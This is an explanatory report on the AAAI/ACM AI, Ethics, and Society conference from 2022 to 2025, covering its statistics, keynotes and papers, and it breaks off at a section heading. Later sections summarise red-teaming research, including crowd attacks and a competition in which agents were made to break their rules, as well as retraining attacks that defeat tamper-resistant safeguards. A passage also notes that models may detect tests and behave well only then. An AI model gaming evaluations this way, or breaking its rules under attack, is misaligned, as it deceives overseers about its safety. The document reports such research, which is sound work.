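# The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2022 to 2025

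## How the conference works and how it grew

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is an annual peer-reviewed conference on the moral, legal and social effects of artificial intelligence. It is organised by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the latter through SIGAI, its interest group for artificial intelligence. AIES began in 2018 as a small gathering alongside AAAI's main conference and has since become an independent event lasting about three days. The editions from 2022 to 2025 took place in Oxford, Montreal, San Jose and Madrid. Topics vary widely, and on the first day in Oxford they included gender bias in word embeddings (numerical representations of word meaning), China's social credit system, and robots that deliberately deceive people.

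Much of the argument over AI's dangers is between two loosely defined groups of researchers. The AI ethics community mainly studies the present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance, effects on workers and concentrated power. The AI safety community mainly studies how to keep increasingly capable AI from causing severe harm, including by acting against its makers' intentions. Some people belong to both, but the two groups often disagree about which problems deserve attention first, and the public letters on AI risk in 2023 made that disagreement more visible. At AIES, the same programme committee considers papers on human extinction and papers on biased hiring software. The papers it accepts and the speakers the chairs invite are therefore some evidence of whether the two communities are growing closer.

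### Chairs, reviewers and sessions

A steering committee convenes the conference each year, and programme co-chairs put the programme together. The co-chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy, according to the guide to the Montreal edition (AIES, 2023). The aim is to attract strong work from all of these fields, including from experts who are new to AI and might advance their own discipline by thinking about it. The mix also helps with peer review, since computer scientists working alone would struggle to find suitable reviewers for a legal or philosophical argument. Montreal's four co-chairs were the computer scientist Sanmay Das, the lawyer Kay Firth-Butterfield, the philosopher Alex John London and the sociologist Jenny Davis. San Jose and Madrid each had three.

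The chairs reject a few submissions without review and send the rest to the programme committee. For Madrid, 42 senior members and 648 other members volunteered as reviewers, according to AIES's *The Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (2025). The chairs then divide the accepted papers between oral sessions and poster sessions, where researchers display a printed summary and discuss it with attendees. The San Jose and Madrid chairs wrote that neither format carries more prestige, and that they assigned papers to make coherent sessions in the time available.

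As the conference grew, a smaller share of accepted papers were given talks. The Oxford guide from AIES (2022) lists 52 talks of four or five minutes each for 79 accepted papers, or about two thirds. Madrid's programme had eleven oral sessions, including four in a new discussion format, and each session on the first day held four papers. If the later sessions were the same size, roughly 44 of 238 papers got an oral slot, fewer than one in five, and the rest were presented as posters.

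### Submissions and acceptance rates

The Madrid programme chairs published a table of submissions, acceptances and committee sizes for every edition since the first. The acceptance rates below are calculated from that table.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Programme committee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% | 44 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% | 88 |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% | 80 |
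| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% | 93 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% | 163 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% | 139 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% | 219 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% | 690 |

For 2024 and 2025, "submitted" counts only papers sent out for review, not the few that the chairs rejected at once. The chairs do not define the column for earlier years. The number of papers accepted in 2018 is uncertain. The table has 61, but the same chairs mention 57 in their welcome message. San Jose's programme co-chairs, Kush Varshney, Marianna Ganapini and Andrea Renda, also gave 57 in their welcome, which follows the conference co-chairs' welcome in Das and Green's *AIES-24 Preface* (2024). The Madrid welcome is worded much like theirs, so the lower number may come from the San Jose welcome. Neither document explains the difference. With 57 papers, the 2018 acceptance rate would be 35% instead of 38%.

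Submissions rose by only two papers for the Montreal conference, from 235 to 237, which is a little surprising because OpenAI had released ChatGPT just over eight months earlier, at the end of November 2022. Both figures were below the 278 submissions of 2021. Submissions then doubled for San Jose in 2024 and grew by another 60% for Madrid. A lag is plausible because authors have to finish their papers months before the conference. San Jose's October date may also have helped slightly, since it left fourteen months after Montreal instead of the usual twelve.

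Madrid's conference co-chairs, Theodore Lechterman and Kush Varshney, took the increase as a sign that the ethics of AI was no longer a niche subject. They are probably right, though the table doesn't distinguish interest in ethics from the general growth of AI research. The acceptance rates give less support to their other claim, that the programme had gone through the "most competitive selection procedure to date". The committee accepted 31.8% of papers in 2025, the same share as in 2019, while Montreal had the lowest rate of any edition, 28.7% in 2023. The chairs may have meant the number of rejections, which was 510 for Madrid, compared with 318 for San Jose and 169 for Montreal.

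The reviewing committee grew even faster than submissions in 2025. The chairs more than tripled its size, and the number of papers per member fell from about 2.1 in 2024 to 1.1 in 2025. Most of the reviewers for Madrid must have been people who had not served the year before, so a change in what AIES accepts from one programme to the next could come from different reviewers as well as different submissions.

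### Attendance, access and money

Attendance figures are much harder to find. The *SIGAI Annual Report* (Das, Mattei and colleagues, 2023) covers a period that includes both Oxford and Montreal but gives no attendance figure for either. *Conference Reports* (2025), in SIGAI's newsletter AI Matters, covers the speakers, prizes and sponsors at San Jose but not attendance. IE University (2025), which hosted the Madrid conference, reported that more than 275 research teams had convened, but a team may send one person or several. That figure exceeds the 238 accepted papers, perhaps because it includes student posters. None of these accounts separates in-person from online participants.

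The 2022 conference in Oxford made the most explicit provision for remote participants. It ran both online and at Keble College, with poster sessions on Zoom during the long lunch breaks, and had a "virtual experience chair", Wenbin Zhang. The organising committees of the next three editions had no such post, and by 2024 Zhang was travel award chair, helping people to attend in person. Remote access may still have continued. SIGAI's officers wrote in 2023 that they preferred the conferences they sponsored to support remote attendance, above all for speakers, and that they told organisers so. They worried that a return to purely in-person meetings would exclude people from the global south and people with medical vulnerabilities. They also questioned what incentive people would have to travel if a conference offered a remote option.

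The conference has had a student programme every year, although its form has changed. In Oxford, the last morning was set aside for students, with 31 short talks followed by posters. In Montreal, the student talks were spread through the main sessions, and the students came from five continents and worked in the sciences, social sciences and humanities. In San Jose, students met senior researchers one to one and over lunch, and showed their dissertation work beside the main-track posters. The Madrid programme also offered mentoring and travel support. SIGAI, AAAI and the US National Science Foundation paid for the student programmes in San Jose and Madrid. SIGAI used to choose and fund individual student travellers, but after ACM changed its procedures, it began giving conferences a grant to allocate. It also relaxed its rules so that organisers could use the money for other people in need.

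The remaining sponsors are mostly companies that build or use AI. San Jose's included Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Sony AI, eBay and JPMorgan Chase. Google, IBM and JPMorgan Chase returned for Madrid, joined by the computer maker Lenovo. AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* for the 2026 edition lists four levels of support, from $5,000 to $30,000, which are small sums by the industry's standards. Sponsors get publicity, some free registrations and, at the two higher levels, a table at the venue. The organisers use the money to keep registration fees low and pay for student scholarships. Sponsorship gives companies a presence at a conference where researchers criticise their products, but the published terms don't give them a say over papers or speakers.

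Between 2022 and 2025, the conference moved from early August (Oxford and Montreal) to the second half of October (San Jose and Madrid). Its proceedings also moved from ACM to AAAI. ACM published the Oxford volume, as the computer science bibliography dblp records in *AIES 2022*. The San Jose papers are on AAAI's website, and AAAI Press published the *Proceedings of the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2025). The organisers' table of submissions stops before the ninth edition, which took place in Malmö, Sweden, on 12–14 October 2026 with Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson as co-chairs.

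### Counting titles

Paper titles give a rough first measure of how the programme's subjects shifted. In the count below, the "generative AI" column includes titles that mention language models, generative AI, or a particular kind of it, such as text-to-image systems. The "safety" column includes titles that mention safety, the alignment of AI with human values, or catastrophic or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Each paper is counted once even if it appeared in several sessions, but a title can fall in both columns. The count excludes keynotes, panels and the student programme.

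| Edition | Titles counted | Generative AI | Safety |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Oxford 2022 | 77 of 79 accepted papers | 0 | 2 |
| Montreal 2023 | 51, from the first five of seven paper sessions | 6 | 3 |
| Madrid 2025 | 50, the first in the printed programme | 12 | 1 |

San Jose is missing because its preface names only the four prize-winning papers. The overall winner has generative AI in its title, and none of the four has a term from the safety column.

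The first column rises from zero to 12% and then 24%. The Oxford zero depends slightly on the counting rule, since one paper there examined "language-and-image AI" and a student gave a talk on memorisation in language models. Montreal's figure would be nine instead of six if it included titles on "foundation models" (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) and "AI art". Even so, the upward trend is hard to doubt. The subject also entered the programme before submissions rose sharply, since the committee accepted several papers on generative systems for Montreal, when total submissions were flat.

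The safety column has too few entries to show a trend, and they cover different subjects. Of the two Oxford titles, one, by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, is about present and near-term AI as a factor in existential risk. The other, by Hendrik Schopmans, is about how experts frame AI's dangers, from "coded bias" to "existential threat". One of the three Montreal titles applies safety engineering to image generators, and another, a single-author talk on conversational systems, may belong to the student programme. Madrid's only entry is about cultural alignment, or fitting a model's answers to the values of different cultures, which is only loosely related to the fear of AI acting against its makers.

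Counting words in titles also misses relevant papers. *Self-Destructing Models*, a Montreal paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues, is about making foundation models harder to adapt for harmful purposes, a concern of many safety researchers, but its title contains none of the counted words. A fairness study can rely on a language model throughout without mentioning it in the title. Titles also don't show whether authors consider themselves ethics or safety researchers, or whether they cite anyone from the other group.

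The fifty titles in the Madrid sample come from the first day, which is another weakness because organisers group papers by theme. A session called "Alignment with Whom?" met on the second day and one on risk management on the third. The full set of 238 papers probably has a higher share of safety papers than the sample's one in fifty.

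## Oxford 2022 and Montreal 2023: before and after ChatGPT

AIES met at Keble College, Oxford, from 1 to 3 August 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released. The five invited talks ranged from auditing to lorry driving, and none was mainly about language models. AIES's *The Program Guide* (2022) lists a sixth talk, "The Limits of Fairness" by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, as cancelled.

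### The talks at Keble College

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened with audits, which check how an AI system performs and whom it harms. Researchers commonly divide auditors into first, second and third parties. According to *How diverse is an AI ethics conference?* (2022), an attendee's report for the AI company Unitary, Raji suggested a simpler split based on how much auditors can see and how independent they are. Internal auditors can examine the code and data, but they answer to the organisation they audit. External auditors are independent but usually have to work from a system's outputs. Both kinds face obstacles. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and then restricted the release of the findings. Facebook acted against outsiders who tried to audit its platform. Still, after the Gender Shades study exposed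 errors in commercial face analysis, several companies improved their systems.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) drew lessons for designing a system of outside AI audits from finance, environmental protection and health, where auditing is much older. It proposed a public register of incidents to help auditors decide what to examine, and an oversight board to accredit auditors and police their conduct. Auditors would also need access to the systems, and companies would have to act on the findings. The paper concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable, because so much depends on the rules around them. Access is probably the hardest requirement to meet, since companies treat much of what an auditor would want to see as a trade secret.

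Karen Levy of Cornell University spoke about American truck drivers, who face both surveillance and automation. She considered surveillance the more immediate threat. She described automation as "more of a slope than a cliff", in the words of *Conference Report from AI, Ethics and Society*, which the university librarian Michael Paulus wrote for AI and Faith. Drivers' work gradually mixes with the machine's, and monitoring comes with that change.

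The roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech talked about robots designed to mislead people, inspired by deception in animals. He wanted researchers to discuss technologies that are undesirable but sometimes necessary, and cited the guidelines on deception from the engineering body IEEE as a product of such discussion. AI safety researchers worry more about systems that learn to deceive without anyone intending it than about deception that engineers build in. The talk therefore overlaps less with their work than the talk's title suggests.

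The other two speakers discussed what a technical approach leaves out. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, compared AI to a mirror that can show people patterns in their own behaviour, but not the intentions behind it or their hopes for a different future. She later used the image as the title of a book. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown, argued that a value such as fairness is too abstract to guide a machine, so designers have to translate it into concrete norms that a particular community holds. A system can then justify its actions by appealing to those norms.

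### Fairness, explanation and two exceptions

Malle called his talk "Beyond Fairness and Explanation", and those were the papers' two main subjects. Of the 77 contributed papers that dblp lists for Oxford, 24 have titles about fairness or bias in AI systems and their data, and eleven have titles about explaining what a system does. Three of these titles cover both subjects, so 32 papers (42%) have titles about at least one. Counting by title again misses some relevant papers, such as one on racial disparities in the policing of marijuana.

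Several of the fairness papers indicated that deleting race or gender from the data does not remove the bias, a practical conclusion that Unitary counted among the strongest of the conference. One group found that models could identify patients' race from clinical notes even after all explicit mention of it had been removed. Another studied advertising tools and found that audiences could stay skewed even when the algorithm had no demographic features. The papers on explanation also warned, among other things, that an explanation can mislead the person who relies on it.

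Some fairness researchers questioned their own field's methods. Standard methods express fairness as a mathematical measure of a system's outputs, such as equal error rates for two groups. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic fairness and structural injustice* drew on feminist political philosophy to argue that such measures miss injustice in the institutions around the algorithm. For example, a bank's model might treat applicants alike even though the housing market treats them unequally. Kasirzadeh returned the next year as a panellist in Montreal, where she spoke about existential risk.

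She gave her Oxford paper on the Tuesday morning, in an hour of fifteen short talks. The two papers furthest from the conference's usual subjects came one after the other in the same hour.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, wanted to connect research on existing harms with research on human extinction. They noted that people who study the harms of present-day AI rarely ask whether it could threaten humanity's survival, while much writing on existential risk starts from AI that doesn't exist yet. Their argument has four steps:

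1. Something can be an existential risk factor without being a catastrophe in its own right. It only has to make a catastrophe more likely or weaken people's ability to respond. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push countries towards nuclear or biological weapons.
2. AI that already exists, or that developers have a clear path to building, is changing who holds power and how information spreads.
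3. Those changes make known dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, more likely or harder to manage.
4. AI can therefore raise existential risk even if nobody ever builds a system with human-level general intelligence.

Their account of rivalry between states shows how the steps connect. American officials describe China's progress in AI as a threat. Whether or not it is one, the belief can feed a sense of an arms race, which discourages cooperation and makes safety precautions look like a handicap. Governments may then invest in autonomous weapons, which raises the chance of war. The paper also covers states that use AI to watch their citizens and companies that can defy a government, as Facebook did in 2021 when it restricted Australian news outlets during a dispute over a proposed law.

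The third step is the weakest. There is good evidence that AI enables surveillance, and some that it worsens rivalry between states, but the link from there to extinction or permanent collapse rests on words like "plausible" and "conceivable". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much any factor adds to the risk. They offer a defence common in this field, that even a tiny reduction in the chance of an enormous loss is worth a great deal, but it only works if we know whether the chance is going up or down. They deliberately left the benefits of AI mostly aside, including its possible use against the same dangers, so they could not say whether present-day AI raises existential risk on balance. They did show that the pathways exist, which was their stated aim.

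Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, looked at both benefits and risks. They defined long-term impacts as effects on people a century or more from now and included four kinds: a change in the odds of a global catastrophe, a change in the odds of extinction, the "locking in" of some feature of the world such as a totalitarian regime, and any other lasting change in how well things go. They sorted the literature into five areas where AI might have such effects: science, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, how people form beliefs and solve problems, and the values that steer humanity's future.

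Their main finding was that the effects could still turn out to be good or bad. Faster science could bring clean energy or let someone with little expertise make a pathogen, and in either case regulators would fall further behind. AI might help countries understand each other and make binding commitments. It might also give a false warning of attack, or reveal nuclear launch sites that were safe only because they were hidden, which would tempt a rival to strike first. Growth from AI could lift many people out of poverty while those with access to the best systems gained more influence. They found it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons lead directly to a global catastrophe, though they thought such weapons would raise the risk.

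The section on science has become outdated the fastest. Its example of an AI research assistant was Elicit, which ran on GPT-3 and helped with literature reviews and brainstorming. It also included the question of what level of AI would be needed to automate a significant part of research. That question is much less speculative now than it was in 2022, because AI systems do far more of the work than Elicit did.

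### Montreal and the argument over which risks come first

In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

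AIES met in Montreal from 8 to 10 August 2023. On the first afternoon, Alex John London moderated a panel called "Large Language Models: Hype, Hope, and Harm", which AIhub's *#AIES2023* (2023) describes in detail. All four panellists agreed that AI was already doing real harm and that talk of existential risk was overshadowing discussion of it.

They reached that view in different ways. Kate Larson, a computer scientist at Waterloo, was excited about what language models made possible in research. But she thought the hype was drawing money away from the rest of machine learning, and that young researchers might leave universities because companies had so much more computing power. Roxana Daneshjou, a physician and AI researcher at Stanford, was shocked by the speed of adoption in medicine. Some hospitals had already connected GPT-4 to patient records to draft replies to patients, with no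 approval process and without telling the patients. She still hoped the technology could relieve doctors of paperwork. Gary Marchant, a lawyer at Arizona State, worried about invented citations and faked video evidence, and knew of at least two cases in the previous year where someone had presented a fake in court. He also wondered what a lawyer who bills by the hour should charge when ChatGPT reduces ten hours of work to one.

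Larson and Daneshjou both complained that people used "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" without defining them. To count as general, a system would need every competence of a physician like Daneshjou, and those of every other profession. The panel thought this was several leaps away from the models of August 2023, such as GPT-4. Models have improved greatly since then.

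Kasirzadeh said the most about the split between the two communities. She wanted them to talk in depth instead of trading insults on social media, and she asked people who warn of existential threats to try to understand everyday harms. Her main fear was that governments would make policy based on the AGI debate. In AIhub's account, the safety side would do most of the learning under her proposal. None of the four panellists spoke for that side, so their agreement is weak evidence of what researchers generally thought.

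*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay from the same month by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the opposing case. He objected to a *Nature* editorial and to other commentators who wanted people to worry about present risks instead of distant ones. He saw no reason to choose, since good regulation has to deal with both, and he thought that splitting the work between separate camps would waste effort. He conceded that resources are limited. However, the panel's complaint was largely about attention from politicians and the press, which may be scarcer than research effort. Neither the panellists nor the essay measured whether attention to one kind of risk was reducing attention to the other.

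Kasirzadeh later did some of the bridging work herself. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she argued that ordinary AI harms could accumulate and weaken society until a shock caused a collapse it could not recover from. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had made a similar argument two years earlier, in the same session as her fairness paper.

Members of both communities took part in Montreal. A researcher from the Future of Life Institute attended, and Timnit Gebru, who had publicly criticised the institute's letter, co-wrote a paper on how AI art affects artists.

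### Who sets the pace

The philosopher Annette Zimmermann gave the opening keynote on the rush to deploy generative AI. She asked who decides what the public gets to decide about, and when. *Deciding who decides* (Dardaman, 2023) reported her argument that control of the agenda matters most. If a company releases a powerful model and then invites comment, the public can discuss how to live with the model but no longer whether or when to release it. Zimmermann proposed combining regulation of deployment, industry self-regulation and new forums for public deliberation. A company that waits for a deliberative forum may lose customers to one that doesn't, so self-regulation and public forums probably depend on regulation to work.

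Companies often say they are "democratising" AI when they release an easily accessible product. *Democratising AI*, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, distinguishes four meanings of the word: letting more people use AI, letting more people help build it, spreading its profits more widely, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. These aims can conflict. For example, publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) lets outsiders build on it, but no democratic body can withdraw it afterwards. Seger argued that access alone does not democratise AI, and that democratic governance has to come first because it is needed to settle conflicts between the other aims. Dardaman (2023), in *Democratizing AI*, found this compelling, but she was not a neutral listener because she was about to publish a paper with Seger on the release of foundation models.

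In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson and colleagues looked for a technical way to ease that conflict by blocking harmful adaptation of a published model while keeping it usable for other tasks. In the inner loop of their training method, a simulated adversary retrains a copy of the model on the harmful task. In the outer loop, the developer adjusts the original model so that this retraining works badly but the model still performs well on the useful task. After many rounds, the model should be a poor starting point for an adversary.

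The experiment used a small BERT-type language model and short biographies. The useful task was to identify a person's profession, and the "harmful" one was to identify the person's gender. The method largely prevented the model from being retrained to identify gender and did not hurt its performance on professions. The experiment was small, and a developer has to know in advance which task to block. The paper claimed only that the method makes misuse harder.

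Later work has shown how hard it is to keep attackers from retraining a model easily. Tamirisa and colleagues applied a related method to much larger language models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Later that year, Qi, Henderson and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attacker's retraining procedure could defeat this defence and a similar one. The Montreal result is best read as an early demonstration of an idea that does not yet work reliably.

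### What governments managed to do

Daneshjou wanted a regulatory framework in place before anyone deployed AI in a high-risk setting such as a hospital, while Marchant preferred voluntary guidelines because government moves too slowly to keep up with the technology.

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, which won a best paper award in Montreal, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho examined how well US federal agencies had carried out two executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act. They broke these down into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that agencies had met each one. They could verify fewer than 40%. Nearly half of the agencies they checked had not published the required inventory of their AI uses, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning. Of the agencies that had to publish a plan for regulating AI, 88% had not done so,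 a figure Dardaman also noted from the talk.

These counts cover only what an outsider could confirm, since an agency may have met a requirement without publishing the evidence. That hardly matters for the inventories and plans, because the requirement was to publish them. According to Stanford Law School's *RegLab Students Make an Impact with Award-Winning Scholarship* (2023), Cui thought that if agencies failed systematically when nobody was watching, they probably lacked either the resources or the will. The figures support Marchant's view that government is slow, but they don't show that voluntary guidelines would work better. The authors drew the opposite lesson, that Congress should give agencies more money and expertise.

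The study had unusually quick effects for a conference paper. Members of Congress asked about the missing documents, more agencies posted inventories, and the White House budget office revised its guidance. The study also recommended that agencies appoint chief AI officers, which President Biden ordered in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but his administration's guidance kept both the officers and the inventories.

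The other prizes went to work on present harms. According to TU Delft's *Best student paper award at AIES 2023*, Agathe Balayn and colleagues won that award for a study of how developers use fairness toolkits, software packages for measuring and reducing bias. The question in their title is whether such tools encourage a "checkbox culture". Renee Shelby and colleagues received an honourable mention, listed in ANU's *AIES 2023 Best Paper Award*, for a taxonomy of the harms that algorithmic systems cause. The printed programme for Oxford has no awards session.

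### Whose data, and whose world

Jamie Morgenstern, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and Amazon, gave the most technical keynote in Montreal. Machine learning usually assumes that a system will be used on data that resemble its training data. AIES's *Keynotes and panelists* (2023) gives her reasons why this assumption fails when the data come from people. Researchers may combine datasets from different settings, such as two hospitals that record the same illness differently. People also choose which systems to give their data to. If a voice assistant misunderstands speakers with a certain accent, they may stop using it, leaving its developers with even less of their speech to train it on. A system's recommendations can also change what people want, and so change the data it learns from next.

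Morgenstern argued that each of these problems needs its own mathematical model. The last one also interests safety researchers. In Montreal, Charles Evans and Kasirzadeh gave a short talk about "user tampering", in which a recommender system that optimizes for long-term engagement learns to shift its users' opinions because that makes them easier to keep.

Paola Ricaurte Quijano, who studies media and technology at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, closed the conference with a keynote on the "majority world", the countries where most people live. In remarks that an attendee posted and AIhub (2023) collected, she said that most of those people are poor, do not speak English and get little from the technology. According to *Seeing the invisible* (Dardaman, 2023), she described AI that entrenches existing inequalities as a "bio-necro-techno-political machine" and called for technologies of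 "radical care" in its place. The term "radical care" leaves open what a developer or a regulator should do differently.

Her complaint applied to AIES too. Unitary had tallied the institutions behind the Oxford talks and found that American and British ones dominated, with most of the rest in Western Europe. Outside Europe and North America, only Japan, Singapore and India appeared.

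## San Jose 2024: testing generative AI and reporting its risks

The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University hosted the seventh AIES in San Jose, California, from 21 to 23 October 2024. Submissions had doubled since the Montreal conference. In Das and Green's preface to the proceedings, the programme chairs pointed to AI's growing capabilities and to new regulations and voluntary commitments on AI safety, and wrote that there was "no more important time for us to convene than now".

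Participants presumably had recent events in mind. At a summit in Seoul in May, sixteen AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. The EU's AI Act had entered into force in August. Three weeks before the conference, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harms.

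Forty of the 150 accepted papers got a talk, four in each of ten sessions, and the rest were posters. According to AIES's *Venue, Transportation, & Parking Information* (2024), the organisers emailed links for remote attendance, so people could still attend online even though the conference no longer had a virtual experience chair, as it had at Oxford.

### Three keynotes and a panel on teaching

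The AIES (2024) timetable lists the keynote speakers but not the titles of their talks. Their arguments elsewhere that year are a rough guide to their interests, but not to what they said in San Jose.

Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, works on language models and the people who use them. In *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2024) attributed several familiar problems, including bias and poor evaluation, to the field paying too little attention to the social setting in which people use language. David Danks, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, had a similar complaint about "ethical AI". He planned to argue in a public lecture, which UC San Diego (2024) advertised for March, that responsible AI involves much more than code or data, and that universities, governments and companies would all have to rethink how they work.

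danah boyd, of Microsoft Research and Georgetown University, was more concerned with policymakers. ILPC (2024), the Information Law and Policy Centre in London, announced a lecture by her called "Interventions Not Solutions in an Era of AI Policymaking". Its abstract describes how new technologies rearrange power and how debate about them often descends into hype and fear. None of the three speakers works mainly on catastrophic risk.

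The conference's only panel was a roundtable on teaching. *#AIES2024 conference schedule* (Smith, 2024) lists five panellists, most of whom had spent years trying to get computing students to take ethics seriously. Emanuelle Burton had co-written a textbook that teaches the subject through science fiction. Casey Fiesler had analysed more than a hundred university syllabuses on technology ethics, and Marty Wolf had helped revise ACM's code of ethics. Amy Ko studies how people learn computing. Amanda McCroskery of Google DeepMind was the only panellist from a company.

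### What counts as red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. It began in the armed forces and in computer security, where a "red team" plays the enemy. By 2024 it was central to AI policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, and required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-teaming results.

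*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which won the best paper award, examined recent red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and surveyed the research literature. It found that the exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what was tested, the people, resources and methods involved, and what happened to the results.

Red-teaming exercises vary widely. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave more than fifty outside experts access to early versions of the model to probe for dangers in their own fields. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors attacked models from eight developers in 50-minute sessions, without knowing whose model they were testing. A specialist with months to work might discover that a model can help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, which a convention visitor would probably miss. A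 large crowd is better at finding the odd phrasing that makes a model insult someone.

Feffer and colleagues warn of "security theater", a phrase the security expert Bruce Schneier popularised for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. If a company announces only that it has red-teamed a model, the public doesn't know which harms the testers looked for or how hard they tried. A clean result could mean a safe model or a weak test. The announcement also doesn't commit the company to fixing or disclosing what the testers find.

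The paper's recommendation is a bank of questions for anyone who plans or reports an exercise. They cover three stages:

- Before the test: which version of the system is the team testing, what harms is it looking for, and who is on the team?
- During the test: how much time, money and access do the testers have, and what methods do they use?
- Afterwards: who sees the results, what does the developer change, and how does anyone know that the change worked?

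The paper argues more convincingly that red-teaming practice is inconsistent than that it is theatre. It acknowledges that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and objects to treating it as a cure for every risk. But outsiders can't distinguish a thorough secret test from a poor one, which supports the demand for disclosure whichever is more common. The question bank doesn't solve this by itself, since a company can decline to answer or answer selectively.

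### The testers' case

Microsoft's red team has probably made the best case for keeping red-teaming flexible. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguished red-teaming, which looks for harms that nobody has thought to measure, from benchmarking, which can measure only harms that someone has already defined. The team's own cases ranged from a security hole in a video-processing application to a chatbot's replies to a user in distress, and a fixed procedure would not have suited both. The team also thought that no amount of testing could make a system completely safe, and that a realistic aim was to make attacks cost more than they are worth.

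That is a good answer to anyone who wants a single standard method, but it also supports the prize-winning paper's main point. If red-teaming is an open-ended search, doing it can't certify that a model is safe, and a regulator would be wrong to accept it as certification. The two sides disagree less about red-teaming itself than about how much weight to give a public announcement that it was done.

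Neither argument deals much with the testers, who were the subject of a workshop in San José, Costa Rica, in November 2024. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (CSCW 2024) examines how organisers choose red-teamers, what blind spots the choice creates, and how hours of harmful content affect the people who have to elicit it, a problem content moderators have had for years. Zhang, Shaw and Anthis (2024), in the paper behind the workshop, treated red-teaming as a matter of labour and well-being as well as security.

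Red-teaming has since become more measurable. It has also become a legal duty in Europe, where the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing since August 2025. The American requirement lapsed with Biden's order in January 2025. Testers have also moved from chatbots to agents, which can act on a user's behalf. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a public competition in 2025 in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 agents break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and nearly all the agents showed most of the forbidden behaviours within 100 tries. The organisers published the targets, the rules and the number of attempts, so readers can judge the result, which was the purpose of the question bank.

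More recently, models have increasingly been able to detect when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 counted this among the reasons testing before release had become less reliable. A model that behaves well because it has detected the test could pass even a careful red-team exercise, and better documentation of the exercise would not reveal the problem.

### When an assistant becomes a companion

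*The Code That Binds Us*, by Arianna Manzini and colleagues, was the runner-up for best paper. It asks when a relationship between a person and an AI assistant is appropriate, and addresses a risk that can grow even when a system works as its makers intended. Most of the authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind. One exception was Shannon Vallor, who had given a keynote in Oxford.

The paper first describes how assistants differ from earlier software. An assistant can seem human, and people may use it for years. It can act with some independence across many parts of a person's life, so it may be unclear whether it is serving as a tool, an adviser or a friend. People can also come to depend on it, emotionally or practically. The paper then examines how these features might violate four values from human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care.

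The abstract, which appears in AIhub's *Congratulations to the winners of the #AIES2024 best paper awards* (2024), lists four risks: an assistant might cause direct emotional or physical harm, limit a user's personal development, exploit emotional dependence, or create material dependence without enough commitment to the user's needs. The last risk, which is the least obvious, could arise if someone lets an assistant run their finances and appointments and the developer then withdraws the product. The user may have been happy with it until then, so satisfaction is a poor test of whether the relationship was appropriate.

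Manzini and colleagues presented the paper on 22 October, the same day that Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots. The paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how common such harms are. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

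Andrea Wen-Yi and colleagues won the best student paper award for a study in which death-penalty lawyers found language models more useful for reflecting on their own judgements of gender bias in trial transcripts than for replacing them. Rui-Jie Yew, Lucy Qin and Suresh Venkatasubramanian were runners-up for a paper showing how privacy-preserving techniques can help companies build surveillance systems that still comply with data protection law.

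### What the tests miss, and who hears the results

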